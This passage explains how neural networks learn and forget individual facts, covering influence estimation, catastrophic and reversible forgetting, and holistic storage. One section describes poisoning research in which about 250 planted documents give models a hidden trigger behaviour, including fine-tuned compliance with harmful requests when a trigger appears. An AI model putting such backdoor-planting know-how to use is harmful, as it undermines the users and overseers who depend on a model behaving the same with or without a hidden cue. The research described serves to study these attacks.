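When exposures come every 200 steps, the right answer becomes more likely than not at the seventh exposure. When they come every 1,000 steps, it never does, because each gain only replaces what the model has lost since the last one. So a fact must appear at some minimum frequency for this model to learn it, however long training continues.

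Real forgetting may slow down with time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German whenever a certain phrase appeared. When they continued training on ordinary text, the switching became less reliable roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If that holds, going from 100 to 1,000 steps weakens the switching no more than going from 10 to 100, and widely spaced exposures can accumulate better than the table suggests.

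### Estimating influence without retraining

Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took almost ten hours. Nobody can retrain a large model for every example in its data, so researchers estimate an example's influence from gradients.

The classical method is the influence function. Assume that training has ended exactly at a minimum of the total loss, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Giving one training example *z* a little extra weight ε adds ε g(z) to this sum, where g(z) is the example's gradient. The network's weights must then move by some amount δ that brings the sum back to zero. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes, so the move alters the sum by Hδ. Setting Hδ + ε g(z) = 0 gives δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(z). Multiplying δ by the gradient of the loss on a test question gives the change in that loss. Per unit of extra weight, the influence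 is

I(z, test) = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Removing the example means ε = −1, which reverses the sign.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which is also its output for each of ten rails. The target is 1 for nine flying rails and −1 for the weka, and the loss is half the squared error. The total loss is lowest when *w* is the average target, 0.8. Each example contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H is 10, and the weka's gradient is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8. The formula therefore predicts that removing the weka will raise *w* by 1.8/10 = 0.18, to 0.98, which is close to the exact value of 1 from retraining without it. The formula is less accurate for the loss on a flying rail, which starts at 0.02. It predicts a fall of 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, which is more than the whole loss.

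For GPT-2 with its 124 million weights, the Hessian would have about 15 million billion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids it altogether. One training step on *z* changes the test loss by about −η times the product of the two gradients, the same first-order approximation that underlies the formula for a single step. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training:

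TracIn(z, test) = sum over checkpoints *c* of η_c × g_c(test) · g_c(z)

A positive score means that training on *z* lowered the test loss. TracIn does not require training to have reached a minimum. But it measures an example's effect at the step when the model trains on it, and has no term for how that effect changes later. If the passage about Harrington were used as its own test question, TracIn would give it a positive score for the step at which the model trained on it, even though the gain was undetectable 9,300 steps later. The disappearance of that gain would count against whichever other examples caused it.

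### Where the estimates fail

According to Speck and Shepard, Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions do not match the results of training the network again without the example (leave-one-out retraining). Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, attribute the mismatch to the derivation, which assumes a single stable minimum and an invertible Hessian. Even the network with four weights has neither. Doubling its first incoming weight and halving the outgoing one leaves the output unchanged, so its minima form a continuous curve. The loss is flat along this curve, so the Hessian has no inverse. In practice, researchers add a damping term to make it invertible.

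The formula also gives each pair of examples one fixed influence, whereas Lee and colleagues found that an example can help early in training and do harm later. They trained a small two-layer network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then finer categories. During the first stage, training on "dog" improved the answers for "sparrow", because both are animals. During the second stage, it made them worse, because the network now had to tell mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining showed the same reversal. Removing examples for a short period did the most damage when their estimated influence was at its peak.

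Lee and colleagues made these estimates using a covariance in place of the inverse Hessian. They sampled many settings of the weights near a checkpoint and recorded whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. With the same method, they also found sudden changes in language models, for example in the influence of tokens that mark the structure of a text. These changes coincided with known stages of learning, but the retraining check was done on the small network, not on the language models.

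*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) also found that timing mattered. It measures an example's influence by how much closer the example's update brings the weights to their final values. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, at most about 1 percent of sampled examples pushed the weights away from those values during most of the first 70,000 steps. Near the end of training, at 143,000 steps, 8 to 10 percent did. Literary texts contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later. But as Speck and Shepard's experiment shows, weights can move a long way within a basin while the model's answers barely change, so an example that moves the weights towards their final values has not necessarily improved any answer.

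Another reason to doubt gradient products is that two examples may have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to their subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. They compared gradient directions in eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, different benchmarks with the same kind of answer scored about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark with two different kinds of answer scored about 0.

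This affects LESS, a method that uses such gradients to select training data. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. The experiment's averages show that two questions of the same type have little in common once their answer formats differ. But the averages cover all pairs of questions from two sets of 64, so at most one pair in 64 concerns the same question, and a shared fact could still connect particular pairs. Correcting "wekas fly" in a true-or-false question could therefore still affect the same fact in a multiple-choice question.

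### When 250 documents are enough

A few hundred texts can have a lasting effect on a large model, even though training on a text once usually leaves almost nothing behind. Souly and colleagues found this by studying poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In their main experiment, the hidden behaviour was to produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data.

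Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but did not need more planted documents. In the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the team raised the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

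This is consistent with frequency matching, because the model matches frequencies separately for inputs it can tell apart. The trigger is a cue, like the name of the bird guide, and every training text that contains it ends in the planted behaviour, whether there are a million other texts or a billion.

The fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. For every planted example, the data also contained a harmful request without the trigger that the model was trained to refuse. These refusals contradicted the planted answers to the same kind of request, but the models learned both behaviours. They still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing, and they mostly refused when a similar phrase replaced it.

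But a model can lose a new behaviour even when nothing in its training data contradicts it. Speck and Shepard's model lost what it had learned from a single reading of the story of Gizmo Harrington, although his full name occurred nowhere else in the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents did not reliably install the behaviour and 250 did, though nothing contradicted either set. Training on ordinary text without the trigger also weakened the German switching, though nothing in that text opposed it. Later training on any subject disturbs shared weights, so a new behaviour needs enough exposures to outpace this loss, as well as a cue that protects it from opposing examples.

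It is less clear why the larger models did not need more exposures. They trained on far more ordinary text between planted documents, so they had more opportunity to forget. Slow, roughly logarithmic forgetting would make the longer gaps matter less. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the remaining forgetting. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold for the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights and saw little change.

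The main experiments varied how much other text was in the training data, but not how much of it contradicted the trigger. A sharper test would add documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger. If frequency matching is the explanation, the planted behaviour should then become less frequent, matching the share of trigger documents that contain it.

This comparison is discouraging for a counterexample such as the weka. A trigger phrase is new to the model, whereas a question about a weka looks much like the questions about other rails that it has already learned to answer. The 250 documents show that a model can learn an exception from relatively few examples, but they taught a response to one phrase and did not change the rule that applies when the phrase is absent.

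### One problem and a million answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematical model with 1.5 billion weights, on a single geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

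The single problem produced more than a million different training examples, because the model learned from its own solutions, some right and some wrong. At each of up to 2,000 steps, it wrote 1,024 answers to the problem, and the program rewarded those with the correct result. Within 100 steps the model solved the problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for many hundreds of steps. Its answers to the training problem stayed readable until about 1,400 to 1,800 steps, when they turned into multilingual nonsense around a correct calculation. Its answers to other problems remained readable.

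The model did not learn new mathematics from the problem itself. Another problem that worked nearly as well asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model was already very likely to carry out all the main steps, and it usually went wrong only at the last one, finding the cube root of 2,048. In 57.8 percent of 128 attempts it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the data set's answer was 12.8.

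Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward. They also trained without any rewarded answer, using only a loss term that favours more varied output. The table gives the best MATH500 score in each case.

| Training signal for the sail problem | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0 |
| Reward for 12.8, the data set's answer | 74.8 |
| Reward for 12.7, the more exact answer | 73.4 |
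| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model can learn to give | 57.0 |
| Reward for a huge number the model never guesses | 64.4 |
| No reward, only the term for variety | 63.4 |

Training the model towards a wrong answer raised its score by 21 points, and training it without any answer raised it by 27, so most of the improvement cannot come from the content of the example. The reward for a right answer does matter, since it brought the score to 71.8 percent even without the term that encourages variety. The reward and the variety term seem to fix overlapping faults, because their separate gains add up to far more than the gain from using both together.

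Some of those faults have little to do with mathematics. On one test problem, the starting model repeated the same word until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues say that fixing the format of answers may account for most of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full set. They found a clear improvement beyond these format fixes for the sail problem. Still, the starting score of 36.0 percent understates what the model could already do.

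The effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights, improved only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent after training on the sail problem. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised its score only to 43.2 percent, so the small gain was not due to having only one problem. This variation between models is to be expected if an example mainly brings out abilities a model already has, but other differences between the two models could also be responsible.

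Training on one problem may bring out quite general abilities. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single selected mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects worked even better.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use existing ones more often. In support of the second view, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, catch up with their trained versions when each model gets many attempts at a problem and needs only one success. Apparently, the base models could already produce the solutions, but only rarely.

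Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that explain why reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on an ordinary large set of problems. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model solved 10.0 percent per attempt and the trained one 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent, achieving 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone achieved 35 percent of the gain.

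So the base model could write most of the solution, but not all of it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, it solved only 14.7 percent of the problems. The trained model's choices therefore add something useful that the base model does not reliably supply. Those choices changed only 4 percent of tokens, but each one affected all the text that followed, and solutions in the combined run were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

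With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, so reinforcement learning had also made the solutions less varied. Such counts are imperfect evidence of hidden ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 23 percent of the time.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits is partly a dispute about words. It always starts from answers the model can already sample. If the model produces a good solution once in a thousand attempts, making that solution the usual one could be called either teaching or eliciting. For a correction, the difference depends on what the model would do without it. When Wang and colleagues trained on a problem so difficult that the model almost never earned a reward, its MATH500 score rose by 9 points instead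 of more than 30.

Such methods would help with the weka if the model already has "flightless island rail" among its likely answers but tends to answer "yes". A few rewarded questions could then be enough to change its answer for many birds. If the model has never learned which rails live on islands, rewarding "no" on the weka can't supply that information, so the developer has to provide it in examples.

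## Why learning new material makes a network lose the old

Developers who add missing information in a separate round of training usually train on only the new examples. Networks trained this way often quickly lose much of their earlier ability, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

New material displaces old through the same conflict between opposed examples, but the network now trains on the two sides at different times. In a mixed data set, the "yes" examples pull the answer back whenever a "no" moves it. Once the "yes" examples stop appearing, they produce no gradients. The balance *m*/(*n* + *m*) then covers only the new data, where *n* is 0, so the probability of "no" climbs towards 1 however often the model saw "yes" before.

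Training on new material can also change a network's answers to other questions. In the two-weight model of the rails, with equally strong features, training on the weka alone lowered the output for flying rails from 1 to 0. Including nine flying rails in each batch kept that output close to 1.

### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on addition problems that involve the number one and then, once it had learned them, on problems that involve the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early work, reports that the network "catastrophically" forgot the first set. The two sets don't contradict each other, since 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 are both true, but the network used the same weights for both.

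McCloskey and Cohen ran a second experiment that more closely followed an older study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. The network again forgot abruptly. Ratcliff found the same in several types and sizes of network in 1990, and French credits these two publications with bringing the problem to researchers' attention.

### How a step on new data changes the old loss

Let g_old be the gradient of the average loss on the old examples, and g_new the gradient on the new ones. A training step on the new examples changes the weights by −η g_new. If the step is small, each weight changes the old loss by that weight's slope times the distance it moved. Adding this up over all the weights gives

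change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, learning the new material also lowers the loss on the old material, and if it is negative, that loss rises. TracIn uses the same approximation for a single pair of examples instead of two groups.

If a network has learned the old examples perfectly, g_old is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts no forgetting on the first step. In the same two-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one flying rail as the old example, the first step on the weka lowers the shared weight from 1 to 0.8 and raises the loss on the flying rail from 0 to 0.02. The flying rail then has a nonzero gradient that opposes the weka's. For the second step, the formula predicts a rise of 0.032, but the actual rise is 0.045. The difference comes from a term that grows with the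 square of the learning rate. From the second step on, including the flying rail's gradient in the updates would counter the forgetting, but training uses only the weka's.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether the dot product shows which correct answers a language model will lose. They gave five open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong, then checked which of its correct answers became wrong. Their comparison used only correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed those of the new material, split by how strongly they opposed them.

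In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model forgot more answers from the third of questions with the most negative dot products than from the third with the least negative. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B forgot 118 answers from the first group and none from the second. The closest result was 32 against 28, for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. The ranking leaves out questions with positive dot products, so it doesn't test the whole range. A strongly negative value can also just mean that g_old is large, as it is when the model barely favored the right answer, and such answers would flip easily anyway.

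The dot product is a sum over weights, so one can measure how much each weight contributes to forgetting. In Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, 52.3 percent of the weights made negative contributions, which totaled −1,851, while the rest contributed +692. Yang and colleagues then froze the weights with negative contributions and trained only the others. The model learned 168 questions, as many as in ordinary training, and forgot none of the old ones, whereas ordinary training had made it forget 188. This supports the formula as an explanation of why the model forgets. Freezing these weights is a limited remedy, because it requires the old questions during training, and the team measured forgetting on those same questions.

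### Stability and plasticity

A network needs plasticity (the ability to learn new material) and stability (the ability to keep what it has learned). Freezing every weight gives perfect stability and no plasticity. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for facts.

They first tested a model on questions such as which country a place belongs to. A fact counted as known if the model answered correctly under many different prompts, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

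Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93 percent within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

The table shows the results of training only some of the weights. Attention layers pass information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately.

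| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned (%) | Other known facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. This method is useful for teaching a format, but it would make correcting a fact nearly impossible.

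### Full capacity, a habit of answering, or overlap

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why the model lost facts. The first is that the model runs out of capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The second is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it knows nothing about, so it may become more likely to answer without drawing on what it knows. The third is that new facts interfere with old ones because the model represents their subjects similarly.

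The three explanations predict different results when the new subjects have unusual names. The researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names combined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If a habit of answering were responsible, both kinds of name should cause equal forgetting. If the model lacked capacity, forgetting should grow with the number of places, whatever their names.

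The model learned all the new facts in every condition, from 1,000 places up to a million. With a million places labelled by name-like strings, accuracy on old facts fell 39 points below its peak. When the places were labelled by identifiers instead, accuracy on old facts fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

The team then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of an identifier. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine, measured before fine-tuning, between the model's internal activity for the new names and for real cities, where 1 means the same direction.

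| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order of the four rows was visible before training began. The activity for real entities drifted by about 5 percent while the model learned the format. The drift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11 percent with name-like places.

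Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which links a key, the internal activity for a subject, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the dot product of the two subjects' keys. This is the same formula as for a single training step, with the dot product of the keys as the gradient similarity.

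The disturbances from many new facts partly cancel, so the typical size of their total grows with √S, where S is the sum of the squared overlaps. The network is more likely to lose an old answer when S is large and when that answer scored only slightly higher than the next-best one. If every overlap were half as large, the network could learn four times as many facts with the same total disturbance.

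But the similarities in the table can't be the overlaps in this calculation. If they were, a million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would give an S of about 202,500, roughly 40 times that of 10,000 name-like places at 0.71, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Much of the measured similarity may be a component that all the model's activity shares and that doesn't matter here. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and claim only that it predicts which kinds of fact cause more forgetting.

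The identifiers are a cue that no old fact contains, like the trigger phrase in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, and this protects the old facts when the network learns the new ones. A correction about a real bird lacks this protection because it has no such cue.

Capacity still matters when a model is full. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small transformer on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned it on Spanish alone. A version trained long enough to be near capacity could learn more only by forgetting more, even with a penalty that protected its earlier outputs. When capacity was not the limit, low learning rates reduced forgetting but required many more steps. The two studies are compatible because the model that learned a million identifiers and kept nearly all its old facts evidently had spare capacity.

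### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model that stops giving an answer may still have it stored. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for losses that brief training on a few old examples can undo. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where further training on the new facts alone brings the old ones back.

Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 4,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. They had randomly split the possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers only from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half, without including anyone from A or B.

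In the version with both attention and feed-forward layers, recall of the facts about group A dropped from about 100 percent to 53 percent within 30 steps, climbed back to 93 percent, and then slowly declined to 75 percent. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and was still 94 percent after 1,000 steps.

To find out why, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model with two layers of weights and a normalization step between them. It shows the same collapse, recovery and slow erosion, but only if three conditions hold.

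*Shared keys.* All questions about birthplaces look alike apart from the name. In the small model, the key of fact *i* is √α μ + √(1−α) e_i, where μ is the same for all facts, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. A step on the new facts therefore moves the internal activity *h* of every old fact in the same direction:

dh_old/dt ≈ −α δ̄

The left side is the change per unit of training time, and δ̄ is the gradient with respect to the new facts' internal activity, averaged over all new facts. The right side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

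*New answers in one region.* The average δ̄ is large only if the new facts push in similar directions. They all push towards the second half when all their answers lie there, but most of the push cancels if the answers come from both halves.

Suppose the model gives "Boston" a score of 6 and "Denver" a score of 3 for a person in group A, both from the first half of the answers, and gives "Lyon", from the second half, a score of 2. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in the second half, "Lyon" gets the highest score, 7, and the model answers wrongly. "Boston" still scores 3 points more than "Denver", and subtracting the 5 would restore the correct answer.

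Transformers repeatedly normalize their internal activity, rescaling it to a fixed length. If the part specific to one fact has length 3 and a shift of length 4 is added at a right angle, the total length is 5, so after rescaling, the specific part has only 0.6 of the length it would have without the shift. As the shift grows, it therefore shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. At first, this lowers the loss on the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with its correct answers, so training removes the shift, which also makes the old facts reappear.

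An equation for the length *s* of the shift describes this reversal:

ds/dt = α √d σ (σ γ_sh − s γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the specific part. The margin γ_sh measures how far the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over what the model currently predicts, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts. Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so whether the shift grows depends only on the sign of that bracket.

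With σ = 1 and s = 2, early margins of γ_sh = 0.1 and γ_ind = −0.5 make the bracket 1.1, and the shift grows. If γ_ind later rises to 0.5 and γ_sh falls to 0.02, the bracket is −0.98 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α γ_sh, which has no term that could shrink the shift, and the small model never recovers the old facts.

The slow erosion has a different cause. Even the specific parts of two keys overlap a little by chance, so each new fact also moves each old one slightly, in a direction specific to that new fact. No term in the equations reverses these movements, and they add up as training continues. When the small model lost an old fact, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. Kaplan and colleagues' account predicts this kind of damage.

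### Taking the shift away

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation on the transformer by removing the common shift from its scores. For each kind of question, they averaged the change in scores over everyone in group A and subtracted this average from each person's scores. This raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 53 to 99 percent. Later in training, only the slow decline remained. The subtraction helps diagnose the forgetting but doesn't repair it, because computing the average requires the old facts.

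In a pretrained model, the old facts come up in too many contexts to take such an average, so the team edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion weights. They removed the largest single component of the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This component held about 15 percent of the squared size of the change. The new facts concerned either 250 invented people with randomly assigned answers or real products and their manufacturers. The table gives percentage recall before and after the edit. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 percent of the old facts.

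| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts after edit | New facts | New facts after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. The edit also makes the model lose some new facts, so it might just return the model to an earlier point in training. The researchers checked this by comparing the edited model with the trained one when both recalled 66 percent of the new facts about products. The edited model recalled 79 percent of the old facts, and the trained one recalled 72 percent.

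Continued training brought back some old facts in the runs with invented people, but none in the runs with real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the information in the names. The name of a car model suggests a car maker, so the shared direction remains useful and training does not push the model to remove it. The two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

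If the explanation is right, training on corrections that all have the same answer should make forgetting worse. Suppose a developer trains a model only on questions about whether flightless birds can fly, so the answer is always "no". Because the questions share a form, a shift towards "no" fits every example. The model never has to learn the birds individually, and no example would reverse the shift. The model would then seem to have forgotten that water rails fly. Palit and colleagues did not test this case, but their result for real products suggests the same outcome.

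### Tokens that the new data never use

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights where forgetting occurs when a model trains on a new kind of text. They trained open models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on 40 million tokens, mostly Korean, and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code. They froze one group of weights at a time during training and measured how much less the model forgot, to find each group's contribution.

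Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the last weight matrix in the model. This matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's internal activity. In five settings, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights between the input and output embeddings removed only 0.4 to 12.3 percent.

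Softmax and Adam together cause this forgetting. An English token that never appears in the Korean data is always a wrong answer there, so its residual equals the small probability the network assigns it, and every step pushes its score down. These pushes would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, but Adam takes large steps wherever the gradients are consistent, even when they are tiny. The missing tokens' rows in the output matrix therefore drift steadily, and no example in the new data pushes them back.

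Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients plus a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. For a weight whose gradients have a typical size of 5 × 10⁻⁸, this reduces the update from 83 percent of a full step to 0.05 percent. A weight with gradients of 10⁻⁴ still takes half a step.

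This one change reduced forgetting by 39.4 to 67.9 percent in seven of eight settings, without measurably reducing learning. In the eighth, the smallest model broke down entirely at its best learning rate. Across six runs of the model with 410 million weights, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 4.6 to 46.6 percent, and the runs with little reduction also learned less Korean.

Models forgot more when more of the tokens in their old test texts were rare in the new training data. The share of rare tokens was 33.9 percent for mathematical data, 55.9 percent for program code and 63.2 percent for Korean. The model with 410 million weights forgot 0.04 nats after training on the mathematical data, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean, though the old test texts differed slightly. Within each model, the share of rare tokens predicted the order of the datasets by forgetting, but it did not predict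 the amount of forgetting across models.

When the new data contained no new vocabulary, the forgetting came more from changes in the feed-forward layers than from changes in the output embeddings. In two Pythia models fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3 percent of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28 and 40 percent. Freezing the feed-forward layers also reduced learning by 4 to 6 percent, because the new knowledge went into the same weights. Correcting facts about birds in ordinary English should produce this same pattern.

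### Competing accounts or different settings

Most of these results are compatible because each describes a different part of the same dot product, which adds up contributions from all the weights. The data determine which contributions are large. New subjects with familiar kinds of names disturb the weights that store facts about similar subjects. New answers from one region shift all the old facts together, and a new language lowers the scores of tokens it doesn't use. One round of training could have all three effects.

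The studies also differ in what they measured. Han and colleagues measured the loss on running text, where every token counts, while Kaplan and colleagues and Palit and colleagues counted correct answers to questions. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, the answers for the invented places were ordinary country names, and recall of the old facts fell without recovering. This looks more like the slow erosion that Palit and colleagues reported than the collapse they reported.

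The teams disagree about whether a developer can undo the damage. Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing one component from each matrix. Han and colleagues tried a similar edit on the output embeddings of three models, including OLMo 2 1B, and reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting. They found that the other changes to these embeddings partly compensated for the drift, and that removing those changes made the forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

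The results may conflict because the teams intervened in different parts of the network. Palit and colleagues edited the body and left the output embeddings alone. In their small model, the output weights also store a bias towards the new answers, and no normalization step reverses it. Freezing those weights during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56 to 61 percent. Damage in the body may therefore be easier to reverse than damage at the output, though the different data and measures could also explain the conflicting results. Applying both edits to the same training run would help show which explanation is right.

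### What a drop in accuracy proves

A wrong answer shows only that another answer now scores higher. In Palit and colleagues' transformer without feed-forward layers, recall of group A fell to 12 percent. Yet for 86 percent of group A facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half, which contained at least 60. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, so most of the knowledge was still there.

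Accuracy can also rise without any gain in knowledge. In the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B went from 87 to about 93 percent on old facts that were not in the training data. It initially got 54 of 422 questions wrong, but on 47 of these it already ranked the correct answer above all other possible answers, and only a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. Every question it newly got right was one of those 47.

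An unchanged score doesn't prove that the network has fully retained the old material either. The probability of a correct answer can fall from 0.99 to 0.55 while it remains the most likely answer, and a little more training may then make the network answer wrongly. The loss would show this decline even while the number of correct answers stayed the same.

No single test proves that a model has lost a fact. A developer can ask for the fact in other ways, check how the correct answer ranks among plausible ones, or train the model briefly on some of the old facts and test it on the others. If recall of the others returns quickly, the model had probably kept them. A fact that doesn't return during training may still be in the model. In the runs with real products, training never brought the old facts back, but removing one component restored most of them. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether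 some of their 15 points reflect lost knowledge or a failure to retrieve it.

An error that a developer wants to remove can also seem to be gone when it isn't. If a model no longer answers "yes" for the weka, it may have lost the old answer, or a shift towards "no" may be covering it. In the second case, later training that undoes the shift could bring the error back, even if no example in that training supports it.

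## How a narrow correction spreads through shared representations

A correction that changes shared weights also changes answers it didn't target. Some of these changes are forgetting, as when the network stops answering "yes" to whether the water rail can fly. But a developer who corrects the answer for the weka usually wants some spread, so that the network also learns that the takahē can't fly. Which other answers change depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

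### Sixteen propositions and seventeen

Storage is holistic when each weight contributes to many facts and each fact depends on many weights. The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrated this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network with four hidden units to classify sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and trained a second network on the same sixteen plus "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no weight or group of weights stood for the added proposition.

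Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like these networks, it contains no separate beliefs that can each act alone, because all the weights together produce every answer. This contradicts the everyday view of beliefs, on which Ann may take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, while her belief that umbrellas are elegant plays no part.

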